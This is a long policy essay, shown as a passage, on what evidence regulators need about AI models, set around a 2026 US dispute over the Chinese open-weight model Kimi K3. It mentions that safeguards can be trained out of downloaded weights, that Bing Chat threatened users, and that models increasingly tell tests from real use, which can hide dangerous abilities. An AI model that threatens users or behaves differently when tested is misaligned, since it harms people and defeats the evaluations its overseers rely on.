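# Evidence standards for claims about competition, safety and irreversible risk from AI models

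## The claims regulators hear and the 2026 dispute over open weights

A public body that decides whether to restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) model acts on claims about what the model can do, whom a restriction would help, and whether anyone could correct a wrong decision later. Much of the detailed knowledge behind these claims is held by companies that build models, sell the chips that run them, or make products with them. These companies are interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose money, power or standing depending on the regulator's decision. Their claims may well be true, but the regulator needs a way to check them without relying on trust.

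In July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced that anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Officials in Washington considered restrictions, and AI developers, chip makers and investors told them what restrictions would do. No single US agency regulates AI. The Treasury can impose sanctions, the Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List (foreign organisations that US firms may supply only under licence), and Congress can legislate. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the government did not yet have detailed safety standards even for American models.

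### Models, safeguards and tests

A trained language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service, so it can monitor what customers ask, close accounts and switch the model off. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, temporarily disabled two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the US government briefly imposed export controls on the company in 2026. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, cannot switch off copies of the model on other people's machines.

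Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse, and place others around it, such as filters that screen incoming requests. A person who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. An analyst speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations said that removing built-in safeguards from open weights is relatively easy.

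A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs defined tasks. One example is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and the testers record how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. Two government bodies used this test on Kimi K3: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI had already tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025. According to Just Security, UK AISI had published results only on American systems until 2026.

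In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbid outsiders to distill their models and accuse several Chinese companies of doing so anyway. The practice matters here because much of the official complaint about Kimi K3 concerned how Moonshot had made it, which is a separate question from what the model can do.

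### Safety, competition and irreversibility

A safety claim asserts that a model enables some harm, or that it does not. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China relayed one in a joint report. An American frontier developer (a company at the leading edge of the field) had reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer judged the model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A regulator can test such a claim fairly directly by giving both models the same tasks. The committees also cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This only partly supports the developer's claim,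 because a model can lead the open-weight field and still be less capable than Mythos Preview.

Competition claims concern who gains in the market from a rule or from its absence. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, saying that rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest AI companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. This charge is about both effect and motive, which need different evidence. An economist could estimate the effect without knowing anything about the motive. In a statement Anthropic published in July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly accepted the claimed effect, granting that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but he denied that this had ever been his goal.

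An irreversibility claim holds that a step cannot be undone. Amodei makes one about open weights, arguing that developers cannot withdraw them after release. His opponents accept this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions from Nvidia and other companies, concedes that released weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The chairmen of the two House committees were worried about a different lasting effect, dependence on Chinese models. They compared the models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. That programme suggests that dependence is expensive to undo, but not impossible.

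The accusation that Moonshot distilled American models is primarily an allegation of misappropriation and does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It becomes a competition claim when someone adds that copying let Moonshot undercut the firms it copied. It becomes a safety claim only with a further argument about what the copied abilities let people do.

### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

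A single sentence of advocacy often combines a factual claim, a forecast and a value judgement, and evidence plays a different role in assessing each. Nvidia and its co-signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Their request rests on the factual premise that open models now give customers an alternative to closed suppliers, which a regulator can check against prices, contracts and usage records. The claim that restrictions would stifle competition or push work abroad is a forecast, and a regulator can at most estimate its probability from comparable cases and buyers' behaviour. "Premature" is a value judgement about how much proof a government should have before it acts. Measurements of a model can show what harm waiting would do, but they can't settle how much proof is enough.

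Amodei wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot take the weights back. These reasons describe how the technology works, and both camps agree that released weights cannot be recalled. His conclusion, as the word "potentially" indicates, is a forecast about what attackers will do. Agreement about recall supports that forecast less than it may seem to, because a model that nobody can recall might still never help anyone do serious damage. Two people could also read the same test results and still disagree about how much extra risk is worth accepting for cheaper and more adaptable models.

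Government officials make compound claims too. Lawfare reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. He also wrote that covert distillation aimed at stealing American technology was unacceptable. The American companies' access logs might help to show whether Moonshot built the platform, but a large volume of queries would not be enough to prove its purpose. Kratsios also praised what he called legitimate distillation, so his condemnation depends on which kinds of distillation law or policy allows.

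### The dispute from July to December 2026

- 16 July: Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users through its own service and promised the weights for 27 July. In blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, the part of a program that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) carried a caution that results from the first hours might overstate how reliably the model works.

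- 20 and 21 July: Parts of the Trump administration were reviving earlier attempts at de facto bans on foreign open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen American intellectual property, and could impose sanctions if they had. He added that the administration supported open-source models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

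- 23 July: The British and American institutes published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They placed the model well below the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting them. Moonshot had not yet released the weights. On the same day two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest AI developers.

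- 24 July: Twenty-five organisations, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among them, issued the open letter. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. By 2 August the list had grown to 235, by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

- 27 July: Anthropic, which had not signed, published Amodei's statement opposing a ban and asking for mandatory safety tests. This was also the day for which Moonshot had promised the weights, and TechInformed later confirmed their release. Authorities in Beijing threatened reprisals against any American penalties on Chinese AI companies.

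- September and October: Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the government made public an order barring DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from federal civilian agency systems. It had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by the middle of that month, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

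- 20 November: The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released their report after a seven-month investigation. They called for a prohibition on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, and for their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* sets out.

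- 2 and 3 December: The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. A day later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he called them important to America's freedom to innovate.

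The dispute was still unresolved in early December. The order against DeepSeek is far narrower than the ban that officials discussed in July, and the prohibitions that Garbarino and Moolenaar proposed would not cover private use in general. The measures closest to becoming law are three bills that would restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that they are now due to go into the annual defence package. The FRONTIER Act faces a rewrite and a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of the bill's two authors may go ahead without her Republican partner.

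### Who took which side

The open letter brought together companies with different businesses. Nvidia sells chips, and wider use of open models could raise its sales, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Meta and the French company Mistral release open models of their own. Hugging Face hosts them for others to download, Replit and Perplexity build products on models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla come from the open-source software movement. Some academic researchers also opposed restrictions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a serious problem for research.

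OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July Axios described it as aligned with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but within days it signed the letter. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI sells closed models and also offers an open one, and its spokesperson had said that Chinese advances showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models but were not an argument against openness. Google, which also sells closed models, signed that same weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

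Administration officials disagreed about open weights. Sacks championed them and accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Kratsios and Bessent generally backed open models but accused or threatened Chinese developers, and other officials wanted a de facto ban. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models. Garbarino and Moolenaar wanted Chinese models out of government systems but also proposed a national initiative to build American open-weight alternatives, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In one statement, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying CSET's translation, *Ministry of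 Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

In much of this argument, people conflated a ban on all open-weight models with a ban on Chinese models. The analyst who spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing for a ban on all open-weight models. But a ban on Chinese models would affect a large share of the open models that American companies use, because Chinese developers lead that category. This helps explain why firms with no tie to Moonshot mobilised within about a week of Kimi K3's appearance. The stated disagreement between Anthropic and the signatories is narrower than the public quarrel suggests. Amodei agreed with them that open weights widen access and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to powerful models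 necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

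## How much evidence a regulator needs before acting

In July 2026 nobody in Washington could prove that Kimi K3 would lead to serious attacks, or that banning it would damage American innovation. Officials had to decide anyway, since leaving the model alone was also a decision. What they should do depends partly on who has to prove what, and partly on how the harm from wrongly allowing the model compares with the harm from wrongly banning it.

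### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before someone acts on it. The two can vary separately. American drug law puts the burden on the manufacturer, who must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Companies can sell most consumer products without first showing that they are safe, and an agency that wants to stop a sale must show that the product is hazardous.

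Suppose that after testing, there is still a 30% probability that a model could let unskilled attackers break into company networks. If the standard is "more likely than not", it hardly matters who carries the burden of proof, because the developer prevails whether the agency has to show the danger (30%) or the developer has to show its absence (70%). If the standard is 90%, neither side can meet it, so whoever carries the burden loses. The burden also decides the outcome when there is no evidence, which is common in the first days after a release.

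Requiring a developer to show with 90% probability that a model is not dangerous sets the same threshold as letting an agency restrict the model once the probability of danger passes 10%. In practice, the two rules differ in who pays for the tests and what happens if nobody runs any.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Decision theory offers a way to choose the threshold. Let p be the probability that a claim of danger is true. Let C be the loss from restricting a model that was in fact harmless, for instance through higher prices and abandoned research. Let H be the loss from failing to restrict a model that was in fact dangerous. A regulator who restricts is wrong with probability 1 − p, and so expects to lose (1 − p) × C. A regulator who leaves the model alone expects to lose p × H. Restricting is the better choice when

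p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

If missing a real danger would do nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, H is 9C and the threshold is C / (C + 9C), or 10%. The regulator should then restrict at a probability of 15%, for example, even though the claim is probably false. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so the regulator doesn't have to express either loss in dollars. In criminal law, a wrongful conviction is considered worse than a wrongful acquittal. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold for conviction of about 91%.

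This simple version leaves out the cost of a restriction when the danger is real. A restriction may also prevent only part of the damage. Let D be the total damage and e the share of it that the restriction would prevent. H is then the damage prevented minus the cost of the restriction, eD − C, and the threshold becomes C / (eD), the cost of the restriction divided by the damage it would prevent. If D is ten times C, a fully effective restriction has a threshold of 10%. If the restriction would prevent only a fifth of the damage, because most attackers could get the model elsewhere, the threshold rises to 50%. If it would prevent only a tenth, the damage prevented equals the cost and the threshold is 100%.

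The people best placed to estimate C and H often have a stake in the decision, and a regulator who takes both figures from the companies lets them set the threshold. In the dispute over open weights, Nvidia and its co-signatories were in effect arguing that C is large, and Amodei that H is large.

The problem is worse when the size of H is in dispute. Someone who asserts that a model could cause a catastrophe raises the estimate of H, which lowers the probability at which the formula recommends acting on the assertion. If H is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%, and if H is 999 times C, it is 0.1%, so a sufficiently alarming claim would need almost no evidence. Claims about cost can distort the result just as badly. If a company persuades officials that a restriction would end the United States' lead in AI, and they put C at nine times H, the threshold rises to 90%.

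One partial remedy is to make sure that p and H refer to the same event. An advocate may have good evidence that a model helps criminals write fraudulent emails, and then multiply that high probability by the harm from a power grid failure. The formula should instead use the much lower probability that the model contributes to a grid failure. The other partial remedy is to calculate from p how large H must be to justify restriction. If the best estimate of p is 20%, H must be more than four times C. People whose estimates of H differ by a factor of a hundred may still agree on whether H exceeds that threshold.

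The formula also assumes the regulator decides only once, today, so it leaves out what the regulator might gain by waiting for better information.

### The standards that courts and agencies apply

Civil courts in Britain and the United States decide most disputes on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. This 50% threshold suits disputes in which a wrongful win for either side is about equally bad. The US Supreme Court approved the same standard for formal agency hearings in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981).

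An American judge reviewing an agency's decision checks whether the agency adequately supported it, rather than whether its claim is true. Under the substantial-evidence test, which applies to formal hearings and wherever else a statute requires it, the judge asks whether the record contains enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion, even if the judge would have concluded otherwise. Judges review most ordinary rules under the arbitrary-and-capricious test of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the agency to have considered the relevant data and explained how the facts led to its choice. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to deregulation. It rejected a decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because officials had not explained why they did not simply require airbags. But in *FCC v. Prometheus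 Radio Project* (2021), the Court accepted a decision on media ownership that rested on sparse data, and said that the Act places no general duty on agencies to commission studies.

Neither test names a probability. Two older cases come closer to the error-cost formula. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), on lead in petrol, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that a small chance of a great harm can endanger public health as much as a larger chance of a lesser one. Four years later, in a case about workplace benzene, a plurality of the Supreme Court said the workplace safety agency had to show, before regulating, that a significant risk was more likely than not. The two rulings can be reconciled because they mainly concern different probabilities. If an agency is 60% sure that a substance kills one exposed worker in a thousand, the benzene ruling concerns the 60%, while the lead ruling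 mainly concerns the one in a thousand.

These tests constrain action more than inaction, because a company can challenge a new rule in court, while judges seldom compel an agency to write one. Many of the measures that Washington considered in 2026 would not be subject to them. Congress exempted export controls from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Congress can pass most economic legislation without compiling any evidence.

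European Union law allows earlier action under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities restrict a product before scientists have established whether the risk is real or how serious it is. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), concerned an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. Scientists disagreed about whether this would make human infections harder to treat, and the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban. It also held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, one that has no scientific support. European Commission guidance from 2000 adds that precautionary measures should be proportionate and reviewed as new data arrive. The rule against acting on hypothetical risk adds a requirement that the error-cost formula lacks, since an advocate can no longer win just by naming a large enough H. But it doesn't specify how probable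 the claim has to be.

### What the "Gold Standard Science" order demands

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), in May 2025. It defines gold standard science as work that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings and assumptions, built around falsifiable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

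Officials who use science to make a decision must also document uncertainties and follow a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, which means judging each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance and then combining the pieces openly. When findings will clearly affect important policies, agencies must publish the data and models, except where national security or business confidentiality prevents it. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where these are otherwise relevant to the decision.

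This last rule comes closest to a standard of proof, although the order does not set one. As an example of the problem, the order cites a federal fisheries agency that adopted a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale while believing it was very likely wrong. An appeals court overturned the agency's opinion. The agency's error was to treat the worst case as the forecast, whereas the error-cost formula weighs the worst case at its actual low probability. If H were 99 times C, a 2% chance of disaster would justify a restriction. An official might exclude that scenario as highly unlikely under a strict reading of the order, or could call it pertinent under a generous one.

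It therefore matters who interprets the order. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Kratsios, issued guidance in June 2025 that requires agencies to report every year on how they apply it. The Environmental Protection Agency published its first such report in January 2026 (EPA, 2026). The order puts a senior political appointee at each agency in charge of handling alleged violations. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported concern that this arrangement invites political influence over science. It also quoted Kratsios's defence that appointees represent the public and should help direct research that taxpayers fund. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group that opposes much of the administration's science policy, argues that officials use the order to select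 the science they like. It gives the example of a March 2026 proposal to weaken rules on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, which the Environmental Protection Agency justified partly by citing gold standard science. The agency's use of that phrase is not evidence that it misread the toxicology, and finding out whether it did would take a review of the studies.

The order would have limited force in the dispute over Kimi K3. Each agency head decides how far it applies to foreign affairs and national security, and it gives nobody a right to sue. If the Treasury had imposed sanctions on Moonshot over Kratsios's accusation of distillation, Bessent could have decided alone whether the rules on publishing data applied.

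### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticized it the following February. That July a group of twenty, including many of the original seventeen, published a revised position in *Science* that incorporates much of the criticism. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explains the revised position in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025).

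All sides agree that policy should rest on evidence. Their first disagreement is over what counts as evidence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. If evidence means only harm that has already happened, regulators cannot act to prevent a new kind of disaster. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) counts theory and simulation as rigorous evidence, alongside tests and experience in use, provided that the methods are transparent, replicable and sound. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, takes the same view and points out that nobody needs to watch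 a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

Predictions about AI have less support than predictions about nuclear weapons, which rest on physics that experimenters have tested in detail. No comparable theory predicts what a language model will be able to do, let alone what attackers will do with it, and the same report calls current methods of testing AI immature. Theoretical predictions about AI still count as evidence, but in most cases they should change p much less than a prediction from physics would.

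The second disagreement is over whether the existing evidence is a fair sample of the risks. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not, and that a high standard of evidence therefore leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler associations remain and are harder to detect. A system can also work well before it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine missions before the launch that destroyed it. Those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings. Hiscott (2025) adds in *Smokescreen* that standard tests of AI models resemble experiments on laboratory mice, which may behave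 differently in the wild.

Gaps in the evidence do not show which way the missing evidence would point. Some benefits are also hard to measure, such as those from small firms' and researchers' untracked uses of open models. If evidence of harm is scarce because nobody has looked, the estimated probability of harm should barely change. The sensible response is to look for that evidence, as Casper and colleagues recommend. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring registration or risk assessments. In their view, limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules.

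Casper and colleagues hold a position close to that of their opponents. In the passage they quote, the 2024 article calls for a high evidentiary standard only where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". By July 2025 Bommasani was saying that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments, and that people had used demands for evidence to block regulation in the past. The two sides still differ, mostly in emphasis, because Casper and colleagues think calls for evidence are dangerous when others will use them as an excuse not to regulate.

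### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the case against delay

History strongly supports that suspicion. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own private research confirmed the danger. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, and two years later the first federal rule required only a single line on the packet saying smoking might be hazardous.

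Oil companies also played down the risk of climate change after being warned about it. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to warming and melting ice caps, and considered a 25% rise in carbon dioxide concentration by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later made projections of warming that proved 63% to 83% accurate. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

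The smoking and climate precedents support different conclusions about high evidence standards. By 1964 the evidence on smoking would have satisfied a demanding regulator, but companies hid and disputed it, so the high standard did not cause the delay. The climate case is a better argument against a high standard, or at least against one that requires observed damage, because the useful evidence at the time consisted of forecasts.

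Neither case shows how often people who ask for more evidence are wrong. Casper and colleagues list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and the alarm was justified in all four. A fair estimate would also need to include alarms that turned out to be false. Casper and colleagues also show that opponents of SB 1047 used phrases much like those of people who resisted action on tobacco and the climate, but similar wording does not prove that the bill's opponents had similar motives or were mistaken.

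The companies' incentives also differ. Tobacco firms all gained from doubt, whereas in 2026 some AI companies gained from doubt about the danger of open models and others could gain from alarm. Hiscott acknowledges this limit to the analogy, noting that some leading figures in AI stress the risks of their own technology. She mentions the cynical explanation that they hope regulators will then rely on them. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. The precedents are a good reason to check what companies know internally, whether they stress the risks or play them down.

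### Whether restrictions on open models need confident evidence

Four months after publishing Hiscott's essay, AI Frontiers ran an opposing one, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Its main reasons are that liability and licensing rules fall harder on open developers, who cannot control what others do with their models, and that if the best models are all closed, everyone else will depend on a few large companies.

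Both are good reasons to estimate the size of C generously. The essay also claims that risk depends on the confidence of an estimate as well as on probability and consequence, but the error-cost formula has no separate term for confidence. If experts' estimates of a danger range from 1% to 40%, a regulator still has to choose a figure and compare it with the threshold. Wide disagreement makes further testing more valuable, but it favours leaving the model unrestricted only if the burden of proof already lies with those who want to restrict it. The essay places the burden there by comparing AI with speech, groceries and electricity, whereas a comparison with medicines would place it on the developer.

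Its argument also relied on the premise that, as of August 2025, even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Six months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported more evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. They also noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This weakens the premise without refuting it, since much of the evidence on attacks comes from AI companies, and being unable to rule out a risk does not establish that it exists. Anyone who repeats the claim now should support it with tests of current models.

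Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. In the previous edition, the concern about acting early was that measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that a bad rule may be hard to remove, which makes C larger. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. A reassuring test result should therefore lower p by less than it once did.

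### A reporting duty and a ban

A regulator with weak evidence can still justify a measure whose burden is small relative to the damage it would prevent. Suppose a danger would do 100 units of harm to society if it proved real. A general ban on the models concerned would prevent 80 units of that harm but impose a burden of 40 units in lost competition and research, so it is justified only if the probability of the danger is above 40 / 80, or 50%. Requiring developers to report their test results and serious incidents would prevent only 10 units of harm, by letting officials react sooner, but the burden would be half a unit, so the threshold is 0.5 / 10, or 5%. A regulator who puts the probability of the danger at 15% should impose the reporting duty and reject the ban.

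Support for reporting rules is correspondingly broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, calls for better reporting by frontier developers so that scientists can study shared risks. Researchers would themselves benefit from the data, so the position of AI Frontiers is more telling. It argues against restrictions but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside tests before a release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and document their decision.

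One remaining objection is that reporting is a first step towards heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is convincing as long as lawmakers do respond to what the reports contain. The other objection is cost. Casper and colleagues reply that the burdens are light and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised much of what the rules would require. But we can infer little from this about the cost to a small developer of open models. And however low the cost or likely the danger, a reporting duty is not justified if nobody reads the reports, because it then prevents no damage.

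Such a duty would also do little about Kimi K3, because American officials have few ways to compel a company in Beijing to report. They can test a Chinese model themselves once they have access to it, as the British and American institutes did in July.

A general ban is harder to justify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a paper on ways to make open models safer, acknowledges that it is unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. The institutes' finding that Kimi K3 was well below the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks gives little reason to put p above one half. A ban would also prevent less than the 80% of damage assumed in the example, because criminals outside the United States could still download the weights, and so could Americans willing to break the law. If it prevented only 40%, the threshold would reach 100%. American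 researchers would also lose access to the models they need to study, which would make it harder to discover that the ban was a mistake.

Narrower bans are easier to justify. Keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, as the House committee chairmen proposed, would be much less disruptive because private companies and universities could still use them. If the worry is that a model might leak government data or contain hidden flaws, such a ban would also prevent most of that damage, since the government controls what it installs. A probability of a few per cent might then be enough to act. The same ban would do almost nothing to stop foreign criminals from using Kimi K3 to attack hospitals, so evidence of such attacks cannot justify it.

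## Weighing claims from firms with a commercial stake

To decide what to do about Kimi K3, officials had to estimate how likely it was to cause harm. Much of what they heard came from companies with money at stake, including Anthropic and Nvidia.

Dismissing either company's claims because of its commercial stake would be a mistake. Logicians call this the circumstantial ad hominem fallacy, which means concluding that a claim is false because the speaker has a motive for making it. The Next Web listed Anthropic's commercial reasons to want Chinese open models restricted, then rightly added that none of them makes the safety case wrong.

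A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take his word for something. If Amodei argues that a ban on use by American companies would not stop foreign criminals, anyone can check the reasoning, and it would be just as good coming from Nvidia. If he says that Anthropic's private tests found a danger, listeners depend on his honesty and have to judge how likely he would be to say so if it were false.

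### How far an interest should lower belief

Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds that a statement is true by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. An initial belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model gives attackers a serious new capability. The table shows what their estimate should become, depending on which of three speakers tells them that it does. The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

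| Speaker | Says so if true | Says so if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that gains from alarm | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Disinterested source | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 47% |
| Firm conceding against its interest | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 63% |

For the first firm, the calculation is (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.12. The firm almost always warns when the danger is real, but its warning is weak evidence because it usually warns when there is no danger too. The conceding firm seldom admits a danger even when it is real, but its admissions are strong evidence because it would hardly ever make a false one. Only the concession would raise the probability above the 50% needed for a general ban in the earlier example.

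The first firm's warning should still make an official think the danger slightly more likely. An official who thinks it less likely is overcorrecting for the firm's commercial interest, unless the firm is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. The firm's silence would be more informative than its warnings. If a firm that gains from alarm says nothing about a new model, the official's estimate of the probability of danger should fall from 10% to about 3%.

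Support from more interested parties strengthens a claim less than one might expect. Thirteen firms like the first, each judging independently, would together raise a 10% probability to about 51%. But companies that sign the same letter have not judged independently, and many of them share an interest. The 235 names on the open letter by early August were therefore much weaker evidence than 235 separate assessments would have been. A signature from a company with a different interest adds more evidence than another signature from a company with the same interest.

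The hardest thing to estimate is how often a firm would make the claim if it were false. Its past statements offer some help. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), the Financial Times found that five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's and Amodei's public statements that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 per 1,000 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A company might talk about danger constantly because it sees a lot of danger, though critics accuse Anthropic of crying wolf. It would be more useful to know whether its warnings vary with the model. Officials could ask Anthropic which of its competitors' models it considers safe to release openly, and ask Nvidia which open models, if any, it would have advised a developer to withhold.

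### Cheap talk, checkable disclosure and costly signals

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert can convey through what economists call cheap talk, where the expert can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Suppose a danger is rated from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Only the expert knows the value. The listener wants a response that matches it, but the expert wants one 10 points stronger.

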